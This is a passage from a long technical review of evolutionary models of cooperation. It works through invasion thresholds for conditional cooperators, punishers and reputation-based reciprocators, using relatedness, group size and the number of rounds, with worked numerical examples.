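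With b = 3 and c = 1, a contributor in a large group with a share x of contributors earns 3x − 1 per round, so continuing is worthwhile only if more than a third contribute. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, point out that cooperators can apply this threshold without recognising or counting anyone. They only have to stop contributing when they are losing, which amounts to θ = c/b.

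If groups form at random, a rare conditional cooperator has only defectors for company, so like tit-for-tat it needs assortment to invade.

### Why average relatedness is not enough

Relatedness alone does not determine whether rare cooperators can invade. Suppose that cooperators in groups of ten give up after the first round unless at least four members cooperate, and that on average one in nine of a cooperator's companions is a cooperator, so r = 0.11. If every cooperator has exactly one fellow cooperator, each earns 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 in the first round and then gives up, so cooperators cannot invade. If instead one cooperator in nine is in a group made up entirely of cooperators and the other eight are each alone among defectors, the first earns 2 in every round and the others lose 0.7 once. Cooperators then average a gain of 1.6 over ten rounds and can invade.

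Boyd and Schonmann (2019), in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, give the simplest version of this problem. Each cooperator pays c, and everyone in the group receives the full benefit b if enough members cooperate. Rare cooperators then invade if

b × (chance that enough companions cooperate) > c.

Relatedness gives the average number of cooperators among the companions, but the same average can go with very different chances of reaching the required number. In pairs, there is only one companion, so relatedness is enough to determine this chance. The regression form of Hamilton's rule leads to the same condition, but calculating its costs and benefits requires the full distribution of cooperators across groups.

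### How common descent clusters cooperators

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied conditional cooperation in repeated games with many players. They concluded, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise it, that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless relatedness is very high.

Boyd and Richerson assumed that each companion of a rare cooperator is independently a cooperator with probability r. In a large group, the share of cooperators would then almost always be close to r. With r = 0.07, hardly any such group would reach a threshold of θ = 0.2, however long its members stayed together.

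But if two members of a group inherited a gene from a recent ancestor there, other members probably descend from the same ancestor. Let R be relatedness within the group, and let λ now stand for 1/R − 1, not for the strength of local regulation. Under island-model migration with weak selection, once j members of a group are known to carry a rare gene, the next member carries it with probability j/(λ + j). At R = 0.07, this probability is 7% after one carrier, 13% after two and 43% after ten.

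The share of carriers in a rare cooperator's group therefore varies widely. Schonmann and colleagues showed that in large groups it follows a beta distribution with a standard deviation about as large as its mean. Most cooperators have few relatives in their groups, but a small number have many.

This gives a simple expression for the chance that at least j of a rare cooperator's n − 1 companions also cooperate. It is a product of j fractions:

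(n − 1)/(n − 1 + λ) × (n − 2)/(n − 2 + λ) × …

In a group of ten with R = 0.07, the chance of at least two cooperating companions is 9/22.3 × 8/21.3, or 15%. The table uses the same formula for the group sizes and thresholds in Boyd and colleagues' model of hunter-gatherer bands.

| Group size | Cooperators needed | Independent companions, R = 0.07 | Common descent, R = 0.07 | Common descent, R = 0.01 |
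|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 13% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.12% | 5.5% | 1 in 180,000 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 770 million |
| 40 | 32 | Practically 0 | 1 in 4 million | Practically 0 |

The 1988 assumption makes little difference when a group needs only three cooperators, but when it needs ten out of 40, the assumption underestimates the chance of success by a factor of about 44.

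Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, questioned another part of the 1988 model, the all-or-nothing response. Their players adjust their contributions continuously to the others' average contribution. In a talk abstract, Takezawa calls the 1988 argument premature and reports that this one change significantly alters the results.

### Groups of 10 and 40

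Boyd and colleagues calculated how many rounds conditional cooperators need to invade when the benefit is 2, 4 or 8 times the cost. In groups of ten where three must cooperate, about 100 rounds are generally enough even at fairly low relatedness, and a few rounds are enough at a relatedness of 0.07. But when the benefit is only twice the cost, no number of rounds is enough, because three cooperators lose by continuing and groups with more than five cooperators are too rare to make up for the loss.

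In groups of 40 where ten must cooperate, cooperators cannot invade if relatedness is at the low end of the estimates for foragers, but they can under plausible conditions if it is at the high end. If 80% must cooperate, cooperators in groups of ten need a relatedness of about 0.1 and on the order of 100 rounds to invade, and in groups of 40 they have no realistic prospect of invading.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the most favourable threshold is four cooperators in a group of ten and 14 in a group of 40, the smallest numbers at which cooperators gain by continuing. At R = 0.07, conditional cooperators then need about 31 rounds to spread in the smaller group and 330 in the larger one. At R = 0.01, they need 7,500 rounds in the smaller group and almost a billion in the larger one. Boyd and colleagues think 100 rounds is reasonable for food sharing but less plausible for warfare.

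Conditional cooperators that invade a population usually don't take over. While cooperators are rare, almost all defectors live in groups without cooperation. As cooperators spread, more defectors live in groups that sustain cooperation, where they benefit without contributing. The population settles where this advantage balances the cooperators' greater chance of living in a successful group.

For example, suppose groups of ten with R = 0.07 interact for 34 rounds, 10% more than the minimum for invasion, with b = 3, c = 1 and four cooperators needed. The population settles at about 25% cooperators, and cooperation continues past the first round in only about 27% of groups. A higher θ leads to more cooperators at equilibrium but makes invasion harder. Stricter conditional cooperation could therefore become common but cannot invade, so only the kind that tolerates many defectors can get started,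 and it stays limited.

Real foragers live with some close relatives, so Boyd and colleagues also ran their model with bands that persist and exchange members instead of forming at random. When at least half of each band moved every generation, the distribution of cooperators was very similar to that with randomly formed bands.

The assumption of weak selection matters more. If selection changed the population faster than migration and chance do, genes would compete mainly within their own ethnolinguistic group. Bands form at random within that group, so cooperators would be no more likely than their competitors to be grouped with other cooperators, and could not increase. Boyd and colleagues therefore expect stronger selection to produce less conditional cooperation.

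### A simple rule for the number of rounds

Schonmann and Boyd reduced the invasion condition for large groups to a short formula. A lone cooperator's payoff per round, v₀, is negative. A cooperator's payoff per round when exactly a fraction θ of the group cooperates, v_θ, must be positive. The group stays together for T rounds.

Under the beta distribution, a rare cooperator's group reaches the threshold with probability (1 − θ)^λ. When R is low, this probability falls steeply as θ rises. Most groups that miss the threshold therefore contain hardly any cooperators, and a cooperator there earns about v₀ once. Most groups that reach it only just do so, and a cooperator there earns about v_θ in each of T rounds. Cooperators invade if the gains outweigh the losses:

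T(1 − θ)^λ × v_θ + [1 − (1 − θ)^λ] × v₀ > 0.

Rearranging gives

T > (−v₀/v_θ) × [(1 − θ)^(−λ) − 1].

The first factor is a ratio of payoffs, the loss to a lone cooperator divided by the gain to a cooperator in a group that just succeeds. The second factor depends only on relatedness, R, and the required fraction, θ, and it varies far more. At R = 0.07, the second factor is 18 for θ = 0.2, 45 for θ = 0.25, 887 for θ = 0.4 and about 10,000 for θ = 0.5. It is just as sensitive to relatedness. For θ = 0.1, it is 12 at R = 0.04, 60 at R = 0.025 and 174 at R = 0.02.

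Schonmann and Boyd tested the rule in simulations of 100,000 groups in which one individual in a thousand cooperated at the start. In groups of about 80 with θ = 0.2 and a relatedness of 0.116, the rule gave a minimum of 9 rounds and the simulation 7.7. In groups of 200 with θ = 0.1 and a relatedness of 0.027, the rule gave 31 rounds and the simulation 43. The rule therefore estimates the order of magnitude.

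Local competition lowers v_θ through the factor Q, and strong enough crowding makes invasion impossible however many rounds are played. In the groups of 80, raising the strength of local regulation from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the minimum number of rounds needed for invasion from 8 to 232, although relatedness hardly changed.

The formula can also be solved for the relatedness that a given number of rounds requires. If the payoff ratio is 1, then

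λ = ln(1 + T)/[−ln(1 − θ)].

For 100 rounds and θ = 0.2, λ is 4.62/0.223 = 20.7, so R must be at least 1/21.7, or 0.046.

| Required fraction (θ) | R needed for 10 rounds | R needed for 100 rounds | R needed for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Bowles's median for foragers, 0.076, would be high enough for 100 rounds at θ = 0.2 but not at θ = 0.5. The value for neighbouring groups, about 0.01, is too low for every entry in the table. At R = 0.01, the second factor is about 4 billion for θ = 0.2, 34,000 for θ = 0.1 and 160 for θ = 0.05, where ten people in a group of 200 are enough to keep cooperation going.

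A payoff ratio of 1 is also generous when θ is low. In the linear public goods game with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators just break even at θ = 1/3, so v_θ is zero and the shortcut fails. The required relatedness then has to come from the whole beta distribution. This gives the following thresholds for very large groups without local competition, beside those for tit-for-tat in pairs:

| Average number of rounds | R needed in very large groups (θ = 1/3) | r needed in pairs |
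|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |

Ten times as many rounds reduce the threshold for pairs by about 90%, but the threshold for large groups by only a third to a half. A higher benefit lowers the threshold further. For groups of 20 with a benefit of five times the cost and θ = 0.2, Schonmann and colleagues calculated that the necessary relatedness falls from 0.20 in a single round to 0.087 with ten rounds, 0.040 with 100 and 0.024 with 500. They argue that foragers may hunt and share food together hundreds or thousands of times in a lifetime. If cooperators give up only after several failures, however, the threshold depends on the number of rounds divided by the number of failures they tolerate.

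### Punishment by a minority

In many societies, people cooperate much more widely than in a mixed equilibrium where a quarter of the population cooperates. Schonmann and Boyd compare such an equilibrium to American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. Among the Turkana, however, virtually all men take part in warfare. Conditional cooperation would need a high θ to produce such widespread participation, but a high θ prevents it from invading.

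Punishment can let a minority get a whole group to cooperate. In the punishment model of Boyd and colleagues, everyone defects in the first round, and punishers then pay a cost to punish defection. If there are enough punishers, the whole group cooperates from then on. With b = 3 and c = 1, three punishers in a group of ten then earn 2 each per round, whereas three conditional cooperators among seven defectors would lose 0.1 each.

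Suppose the first round of punishing lowers each punisher's payoff by 1 in a group of ten and by 4 in a group of 40. At R = 0.07, punishers can invade groups of ten that last about 4 rounds on average if three punishers are enough, while conditional cooperators need 31 rounds even at their best threshold. In groups of 40 where ten punishers are enough, punishers need 38 rounds and conditional cooperators need 330. At R = 0.01, punishers need 81 rounds in groups of ten but about 360,000 in groups of 40. These figures are a best case for punishment because they assume that punished people never defect again and that monitoring doesn't lower payoffs.

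Earlier models did not easily explain how punishment could begin, because they assumed that punishers punish every defector whatever the others do. A lone punisher then has to punish all the defectors in the group without help. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) instead assumes that punishers signal their willingness to punish and act only if at least τ others signal too, so a lone punisher bears only the cost of signalling. It also assumes that the cost to each punisher falls as more people join in. In the paper's main case, punishing a defector costs each punisher 1.5c divided by the square of the number of punishers, which is 1.5c for a lone punisher and about 0.09c for each of four.

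In one model, groups of 18 stay together for 25 rounds on average. When groups form at random, punishers who won't act alone can't invade a population without punishers. With a relatedness of 0.07 and a benefit of four times the cost, punishers who need one, two or three others can invade. With a benefit of only twice the cost, none of these types can. If punishment requires only four of the 18 members, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains they could reach with higher thresholds.

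Like the 1988 model, this model assumes that each companion of a punisher is a punisher independently of the others, so it underestimates how easily punishers invade. In a group of 18 with a relatedness of 0.07, a rare punisher has an 11% chance of being with at least three others under that assumption, and a 16% chance if common descent makes companions alike. At a relatedness of 0.01, the chance is 0.3% even with common descent. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles found that punishers could invade at relatedness below 0.07, and in groups of 72, if the benefit was somewhat higher relative to the cost.

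They also tested two kinds of cheat. Liars signal and cooperate in the first round but never punish, so they can help trigger the punishment of defectors without doing any of it. Liars lose this advantage if signaling lowers their payoff enough. The other cheats cooperate as soon as they see enough signals, but never punish. They replace the defectors and then coexist with the punishers, whose frequency hardly changes. Punishers persist because some groups contain exactly the number needed, and in those groups a punisher who stopped punishing would lose the benefits of cooperation.

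Assortment does not raise the threshold over time, because punishers who require more companions cannot invade a population of punishers who require fewer. The model therefore predicts that only some members of a group will punish, which Boyd, Gintis and Bowles consider consistent with ethnographic observations.

Punishment can also stabilise behaviour that benefits nobody, so its stabilising effect doesn't explain why the behaviour is cooperative. Boyd and colleagues look for the explanation in the invasion stage, when rare punishers spread only if the groups they change do better than others. Groups must differ enough for this to happen. With a relatedness of 0.01, even punishers can invade only if groups are small or a very small minority of punishers is enough.

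## Reputation and help passed on to others

Tit-for-tat and conditional cooperation work only if the same individuals keep meeting. People also help strangers whom they will probably never see again, and they may do so selectively in two ways. In indirect (or downstream) reciprocity, individuals help those known to have helped others. In generalised (or upstream) reciprocity, they help anyone after someone has helped them.

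### Refusing known defectors

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population in which random strangers meet and a cooperator refuses to help anyone it knows to be a defector. Such a cooperator is called a discriminator. It knows its partner's reputation with probability q, and if it doesn't, it helps. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, reduced the idea to four payoffs, shown here with the values for b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5 in brackets:

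| | Partner is a discriminator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | b − c (2) | −c(1 − q) (−0.5) |
| Defector | b(1 − q) (1.5) | 0 (0) |

If almost everybody is a discriminator, a rare defector earns b(1 − q) and the others earn b − c. Discriminators therefore persist if

q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators must know the reputation of more than a third of the people they meet. Nowak and Sigmund compared this condition to Hamilton's rule, with acquaintance in place of relatedness. But a high q does not help a lone discriminator, because knowing people's reputations does not change whom it meets. It loses c(1 − q) on average to each defector it meets, while the defectors lose nothing.

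Assortment changes this. If a rare discriminator is paired with another one with probability r, it earns

r(b − c) − (1 − r)c(1 − q).

This is positive if

r > c(1 − q)/(b − cq).

This is the invasion threshold for tit-for-tat with q in place of w, because dividing all four payoffs by 1 − q turns them into the payoffs of the repeated game.

### What the reputation probability leaves out

A discriminator can recognise a defector only if someone has seen the defector refuse to help and the news has spread. In one set of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each interaction and the benefit was ten times the cost. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over the long run when it had 20 members, 47% when it had 50 and 18% when it had 100. In the larger populations, the same number of onlookers was a smaller share of those who needed the information.

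Nowak and Sigmund also analysed image scoring, in which each player has a good or a bad score depending on what it did the last time somebody needed its help. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a potential helper or a potential recipient. Newcomers start with a good score, so a defector can exploit discriminators until it first refuses to help. This means q > c/b is no longer enough for discriminators to persist. The average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 5 when q = 0.5 and about 2.2 when q = 0.9.

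Image scoring has a more serious flaw, which is that a discriminator who refuses a defector gets a bad score itself. Other discriminators then refuse to help it. With random meetings, discriminators spread only if their share of the population is above

c(2 − w)/(bwq),

where w is the chance of another round. With ten rounds on average and q = 0.9, this is 45%. The four simple payoffs would put it at 5.6%.

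The flaw also raises the assortment that rare discriminators need. Suppose that players live for many rounds, so that all defectors have bad scores. A discriminator helps if it doesn't know its partner's score, or if it knows the score and it is good. If a share g of the discriminators have good scores, then g = 1 − q + qrg, which gives g = (1 − q)/(1 − qr). At q = 0.9 and r = 0.05, only about 10% of discriminators have a good score at any time, and they help each other in only about a fifth of their meetings. Putting these chances into the payoffs shows that discriminators invade if

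br(1 + q − qr) > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.9, r must exceed 0.19, compared with 0.048 under the simple payoffs.

As with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators can spread among discriminators by chance and let defectors in, and Nowak and Sigmund's simulations went through endless cycles of this kind. In a version with exactly two rounds and full information, b = 3 and c = 1 give three possible outcomes when a few defectors appear in a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators:

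- If discriminators make up more than two thirds, defectors decline immediately.
- If they make up between a half and two thirds, defectors increase for a while but then die out, and discriminators end up more common than before.
- If they make up less than half, defectors take over.

Frequent mutation to defection therefore protects cooperation, because it keeps restoring the discriminators before their share falls below half.

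### Judging a refusal

To repair image scoring, a rule must distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed such a rule in 1986, based on "standing". Players start in good standing and lose it only by refusing to help somebody else in good standing. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compare four rules of judgement:

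| Rule | Helps a good player | Refuses a good player | Helps a bad player | Refuses a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose everyone agrees on each player's reputation. A good name is worth b, because on average it brings help once before the player is judged again. Under image scoring, a player who gives up c to help anyone, good or bad, earns a good name, so it has no reason to refuse defectors. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a player can earn a good name by refusing a bad player, without giving up c, so discriminating is the best policy.

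Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that make cooperation stable in this way and found eight, known as the "leading eight". Under all eight, helping a good player earns a good reputation, refusing to help one earns a bad reputation, and a good player who refuses to help a bad one keeps its good reputation. The rules differ in the reputation they assign to a good player who helps a bad one, and to a bad player who helps or refuses to help another bad one.

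The last of these cases matters for invasion. Under Simple Standing, a defector that refuses a bad player gets a good name, even if its own name was bad. In a population of defectors, about half of them therefore have a good name at any time, and knowing a defector's reputation exposes it only half the time. This amounts to replacing q with q/2 in the simple invasion threshold. For b = 3, c = 1 and players who live for many rounds, the assortment that rare discriminators need is:

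| Reputation probability (q) | Simple payoffs | Image scoring | Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Simple Standing makes discriminators harder to displace once they are common, but it doesn't make it easier for them to invade. Under four of the leading eight norms, a bad player who refuses to help another bad player stays bad, so defectors in a population of defectors all end up with bad reputations. The simple payoffs then apply again, as long as a discriminator who unknowingly helps a defector keeps its good reputation.

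Rules based on standing also require a lot of information. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know the recipient's standing, which depends on how the recipient treated others, on those others' standing, and so on. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) studied what players can achieve if they know only how often their partner has defected. Two players in their model cooperate if both have few enough defections on record, and otherwise both defect.

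Records that count a defection equally whoever the partner was cannot support cooperation in the donation game. Under such records, players have a reason to discriminate only if cooperating gives up less payoff with a cooperator than with a defector. Neither the donation game nor the textbook prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. Lowering the temptation payoff, T, to 3.5 makes cooperation possible, but when lives are long and errors rare, at most a third of the population can cooperate. Always defecting remains stable in every case.

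### Errors and private opinions

The leading eight were found by assuming that everybody holds the same opinion of each player. In practice, people see different events and make mistakes, and Nowak and Sigmund already warned that an error about somebody's standing can spread. For example, an observer who wrongly thinks the recipient was good will condemn a justified refusal to help.

Murase and Hilbe showed that the stability of cooperation depends on how strongly opinions are correlated. In the extreme case, a single random observer sees each interaction and never discusses it. Opinions are then independent, so a player's own view of its partner doesn't help it predict the observer's view. To the observer, a discriminator seems to help and refuse at random. A player therefore does best by always helping or always refusing, depending on the payoffs, and Murase and Hilbe proved that no norm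 that sustains cooperation is evolutionarily stable in this case. They left open whether a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators could be.

If everybody sees every interaction but judges it privately, with occasional errors, opinions agree much more often. Simple Standing is then stable, but only if b/c is between about 1 and 2. The upper limit arises because about half the players a discriminator considers bad are good in any other observer's eyes. A discriminator that refuses to help a player it considers bad therefore loses its own good name, worth b, about half the time. If b/2 exceeds c, helping everybody gives a higher payoff than discriminating. With b = 3 and c = 1, unconditional cooperators would displace the discriminators, and defectors could then spread.

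When players judge each other privately, Stern Judging is unstable at every b/c, but gossip can stabilize it if it makes opinions agree often enough. For b = 3, c = 1 and an error in 2% of judgements, Murase and Hilbe's conditions require that when one player considers a third party good, another agrees at least 67% of the time, compared with 50% if their opinions were independent. At 67% agreement, each player considers only about 60% of the others good, so players help in only about 60% of meetings.

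### Punishing hidden defectors

Defectors may also disguise what they do. In Murase (2024), *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, everybody agrees on reputations, but an observer recognises a defection as such only with probability ξ and otherwise takes it for help. If judgement errors are negligible, norms that tell players to refuse bad partners are stable only when

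ξb > c.

As with q, the chance must exceed c/b, which is one third for b = 3 and c = 1.

Players may instead punish bad partners, paying a cost to make them lose an amount β. A good name is then worth b + β, because it brings help and also prevents punishment, so the condition becomes

ξ(b + β) > c,

provided that b + β is also greater than the cost of punishing. With β = 3 and a punishment cost of 1.2, ξ need only exceed one sixth. Between one sixth and one third, punishment can therefore sustain cooperation where refusal alone cannot. It also costs little when errors are rare, since people then seldom have a bad name to punish. If 1% of judgements are wrong, the average payoff is 1.94 under the punishing norm, compared with 1.98 under a refusing norm that works.

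Ohtsuki and others had earlier assumed that every defection was visible, and found that punishment was rarely the most efficient solution. Murase found the opposite for defections that are hard to detect, but still assumed that reputations are shared. The result also concerns only whether cooperation can persist, and always-defect is stable in Murase's model too.

### Passing help on around a ring

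Generalised reciprocity requires no knowledge of anybody's reputation. Boyd and Richerson (1989) studied it in a ring, where each player can help only the next one. A reciprocator helps in the first round and afterwards only if the player behind it has just helped it. As Masuda (2011) recounts in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity*, a ring of N reciprocators resists a single defector if

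w^(N−1) > c/b.

For N = 2, this is the condition for tit-for-tat. In larger rings, a defector keeps receiving help until the effect of its refusal has passed all the way round. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, rings of up to 11 players can resist a defector.

The same ring also shows how much assortment rare reciprocators need. Suppose that each of the other players in a rare reciprocator's ring is independently a reciprocator with probability r. Reciprocators then invade if

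(br − c)[1 + wr + … + (wr)^(N−2)] + (b − c)(wr)^(N−1)/(1 − w) > 0.

The first part covers the rounds before help can return to the individual who gave it, and the second covers the rounds afterwards, when help continues only if the whole ring reciprocates. At w = 0.9, the threshold for r is 0.048 in a pair, 0.18 in a ring of three and 0.26 in a ring of four, and it approaches c/b in long rings. A ring of 11 can therefore keep defectors out, but it needs almost as much assortment to get started as one-off cooperation does.

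Boyd and Richerson also studied players who keep helping the next player only if that player helps the one after it. According to Nowak and Sigmund, Boyd and Richerson found this version more effective but harder to carry out, and concluded that both versions are less likely to evolve than reciprocity in pairs. Masuda extended the version without reputation to networks, expecting that the many triangles in real social networks might work like small rings. The triangles lowered the necessary w only slightly, because most of the help passes out of them to the rest of the network.

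### Generalised reciprocity among strangers

Rankin and Taborsky (2009), in *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity*, modelled generalised reciprocity without the ring. Everybody meets a new partner in each round, and a generalised reciprocator treats its partner as its previous partner treated it. In the first round it helps with probability a. Partners are assorted as in Grafen's model, with the same r at every frequency.

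Rankin and Taborsky consider generalised reciprocity able to evolve if it is stable against both unconditional cooperators and defectors. It cannot be stable against both when individuals meet at random, whatever the payoffs, because the condition for keeping out one type is the exact opposite of the condition for keeping out the other.

In the donation game, generalised reciprocators can invade defectors if r > c/b, the same threshold as for unconditional cooperators. Each act of help costs the donor c and gives b to another reciprocator with probability r, so the strategy's expected net gain per act is br − c. More rounds increase the number of such acts but don't change the threshold. Above that threshold, however, unconditional cooperators can invade the reciprocators.

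Stability against both types requires that two cooperators gain less together than the sum of their separate contributions. Let d be the extra payoff to each player when both cooperate, which is negative in this case. In a prisoner's dilemma, generalised reciprocity is stable if

c − ad < br < c − d(a + r).

The textbook prisoner's dilemma corresponds to b = 4, c = 1 and d = −1. With these values and a = 0.5, generalised reciprocity is stable if r is between 0.375 and 0.5. Even then, players help in only half of their meetings, because the share who help stays at its first-round value.

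In the snowdrift game, Rankin and Taborsky use the payoffs T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0, and the condition is

c(2 − a)/[2(1 − a + r)] < b < c(2 − a − r)/[2(1 − a)].

With b = 3, c = 1 and a = 0.9, it holds for r between 0.08 and 0.5. Cooperators need much less assortment in a snowdrift game because a lone cooperator already does better than the defectors around it.

Experiments have found generalised reciprocity in people and Norway rats. Rankin and Taborsky suggest that it may be widespread because it requires little memory. But their model assumes global competition, and they note that Taylor's cancellation can apply when assortment comes from limited dispersal.

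### Combining reputation with passing help on

Cooperation can persist without assortment between partners in models that combine upstream and downstream reciprocity. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2025) extends a two-player model from *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (2023) to groups of any size. Each member of a random group of N can give up c to provide a benefit b, which is divided among the others. An integrated reciprocator helps everyone in its group if it received help in the previous round, and otherwise helps only members with a good reputation.

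If b/c is greater than 2, integrated reciprocators can invade defectors and then coexist with them. Their share settles at

1 − [c/(b − c)]^(1/(N−1)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 50% in pairs, 16% in groups of five and 7% in groups of ten.

Integrated reciprocators can invade without assortment because, in the model, only players who behave exactly like them have a good name, and nobody makes mistakes. A lone integrated reciprocator among defectors receives no help and meets nobody with a good name, so it never helps anyone and never loses c. Defectors cannot imitate a good name, so reputation works like a green beard.

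The result also changes if keeping track of both help and reputations itself lowers a player's payoff. With b = 3, c = 1 and a reduction of 0.05 per round, integrated reciprocators in pairs must make up at least 5.6% of the population before they can spread, and they settle at 44%. If the reduction is above 0.125, they die out.

*Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) assigns the two behaviours to separate individuals. Upstream reciprocators lose to defectors on their own, but they can survive if enough downstream reciprocators help those of them with a good reputation. For example, if upstream reciprocators help in 30% of meetings and 60% of them have a good reputation, then with b = 3 and c = 1 they earn more than defectors once downstream reciprocators exceed a sixth of the population. This calculation treats both percentages as fixed, although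 in reality a player's reputation would depend on how often it helps.

In Dubey and Chakraborty's simulations of finite networks, upstream reciprocators were most common at an intermediate number of neighbours, where they could cluster without meeting too many defectors. Downstream reciprocators sometimes helped them and sometimes displaced them, depending on whether players updated their reputations and experiences across the whole population or only locally.

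## The thresholds compared

The thresholds so far concern relatedness, the number of neighbours, group structure, the chance of another round and knowledge of reputations. Nowak compared five of them in the 2006 paper that also gives the simple payoffs for discriminators. The table applies each rule to b = 3 and c = 1 and shows whether cooperators who meet its condition increase when rare, without further assortment.

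| Mechanism | Rule | With b = 3 and c = 1 | Do rare cooperators increase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | Full siblings, but not half-siblings | Yes |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | Fewer than three neighbours | Yes |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | More than one group for every two members of a group | Yes |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | More than 1.5 rounds on average | No |
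| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | Reputation known in more than a third of meetings | No |

### The group-selection rule

The rule for groups comes from a model by Traulsen and Nowak, with m groups of at most n members. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff, and their offspring join the same group. When a group outgrows n members, a random member usually dies, but occasionally the group splits in two and a random group dies out.

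Because groups rarely split, each one becomes uniform before it does. A lone cooperator's descendants therefore have to take over their own group first and then the population of groups. Inside the group, a cooperator earns c + b/(n − 1) less than a defector, since it bears the cost and has one cooperator fewer among its companions. Over the n − 1 steps from one cooperator to n, this disadvantage adds up to (n − 1)c + b. A group of cooperators then earns b − c more than a group of defectors at each of the m − 1 steps from one such group to m. Under weak selection, a lone cooperator has a better chance of taking over than a neutral type if

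(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b.

This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is approximately b/c > 1 + n/m when there are many groups. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition requires at least eight groups of ten, or at least 53 groups of 100. More groups help because the gains between groups accumulate over more steps, while the loss inside the first group stays the same.

Migration makes the condition stricter. Nowak gives the rule as b/c > 1 + μ + n/m, where μ is the average number of migrants a group takes in over its lifetime. If b = 3 and c = 1, μ must be less than 2 even with very many groups, and a group's lifetime may span many generations.

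### Why two of the rules do not cover invasion

Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, express each mechanism as a change in the payoffs R, S, T and P, after which one can treat the population as if it mixed at random. In the donation game, the five changed games take only two forms:

| Payoff to | Kin, groups and networks | Direct and indirect reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator paired with a cooperator | b − c | b − c |
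| Cooperator paired with a defector | H − c | −c(1 − s) |
| Defector paired with a cooperator | b − H | b(1 − s) |
| Defector paired with a defector | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, s stands for w or q, and the payoffs for repeated games are averages per round. In the left-hand column, H is an amount that population structure in effect transfers from defectors to cooperators. It equals rb when individuals meet as in Grafen's model and b × m/(m + n) in the group model, so m/(m + n) plays the part of r. On a network with k neighbours, where k is at least 3,

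H = [(b − c)k − 2c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

Cooperators do better than defectors at every frequency if H > c, and this condition gives the first three rules in Nowak's list. With four neighbours, b = 3 and c = 1, H is 0.6, the value it would have if r were 0.2. The actual assortment on such a network is one third, and the difference is due to local competition.

Reciprocators, by contrast, resist a few defectors if s > c/b but can't invade without assortment.

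Nowak distinguishes three grades of success: cooperators can resist rare defectors, do better than defectors when they make up half the population, or do so when they make up only a third. Under weak selection, the last condition gives a lone cooperator a better chance of taking over a finite population than a neutral type would have. Kin, groups and networks each have a single threshold for all three grades. For reciprocity with b = 3 and c = 1, w or q must exceed 1/3 for the first grade, 1/2 for the second and 3/5 for the third. Even at 3/5, a lone reciprocator in a large population is at a disadvantage at first, and reciprocators can approach a third of the population only by chance.

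The comparison changes for the textbook prisoner's dilemma, where Taylor and Nowak's formulas require w or q to exceed 1/2 for reciprocators to persist. In the group model, m/(m + n) must exceed 1/3 for cooperators to invade and 1/2 for them to persist, the same values as for r. On networks with three or more neighbours, defectors take over completely.

Their thresholds for kin are 1/4 and 2/3, not 1/3 and 1/2. They add r times the partner's payoff to a player's own. This counterfactual method of measuring costs and benefits gives the thresholds derived earlier for behaviour that evolves in small steps, not those for all-or-nothing strategies.

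### Direct and indirect reciprocity on one scale

To compare the two kinds of reciprocity, one can ask how much assortment each still needs to invade. With s for w or q, the answer is

r > c(1 − s)/(b − cs),

which for b = 3 and c = 1 is 0.20 at s = 0.5 and 0.048 at s = 0.9. Cooney (2020), in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, explains why the formulas match. In both cases, a defector exploits a conditional cooperator in a fraction 1 − s of their encounters and gets nothing in the rest. For tit-for-tat the exploited fraction is the first round, and for discriminators it is the meetings with strangers of unknown reputation.

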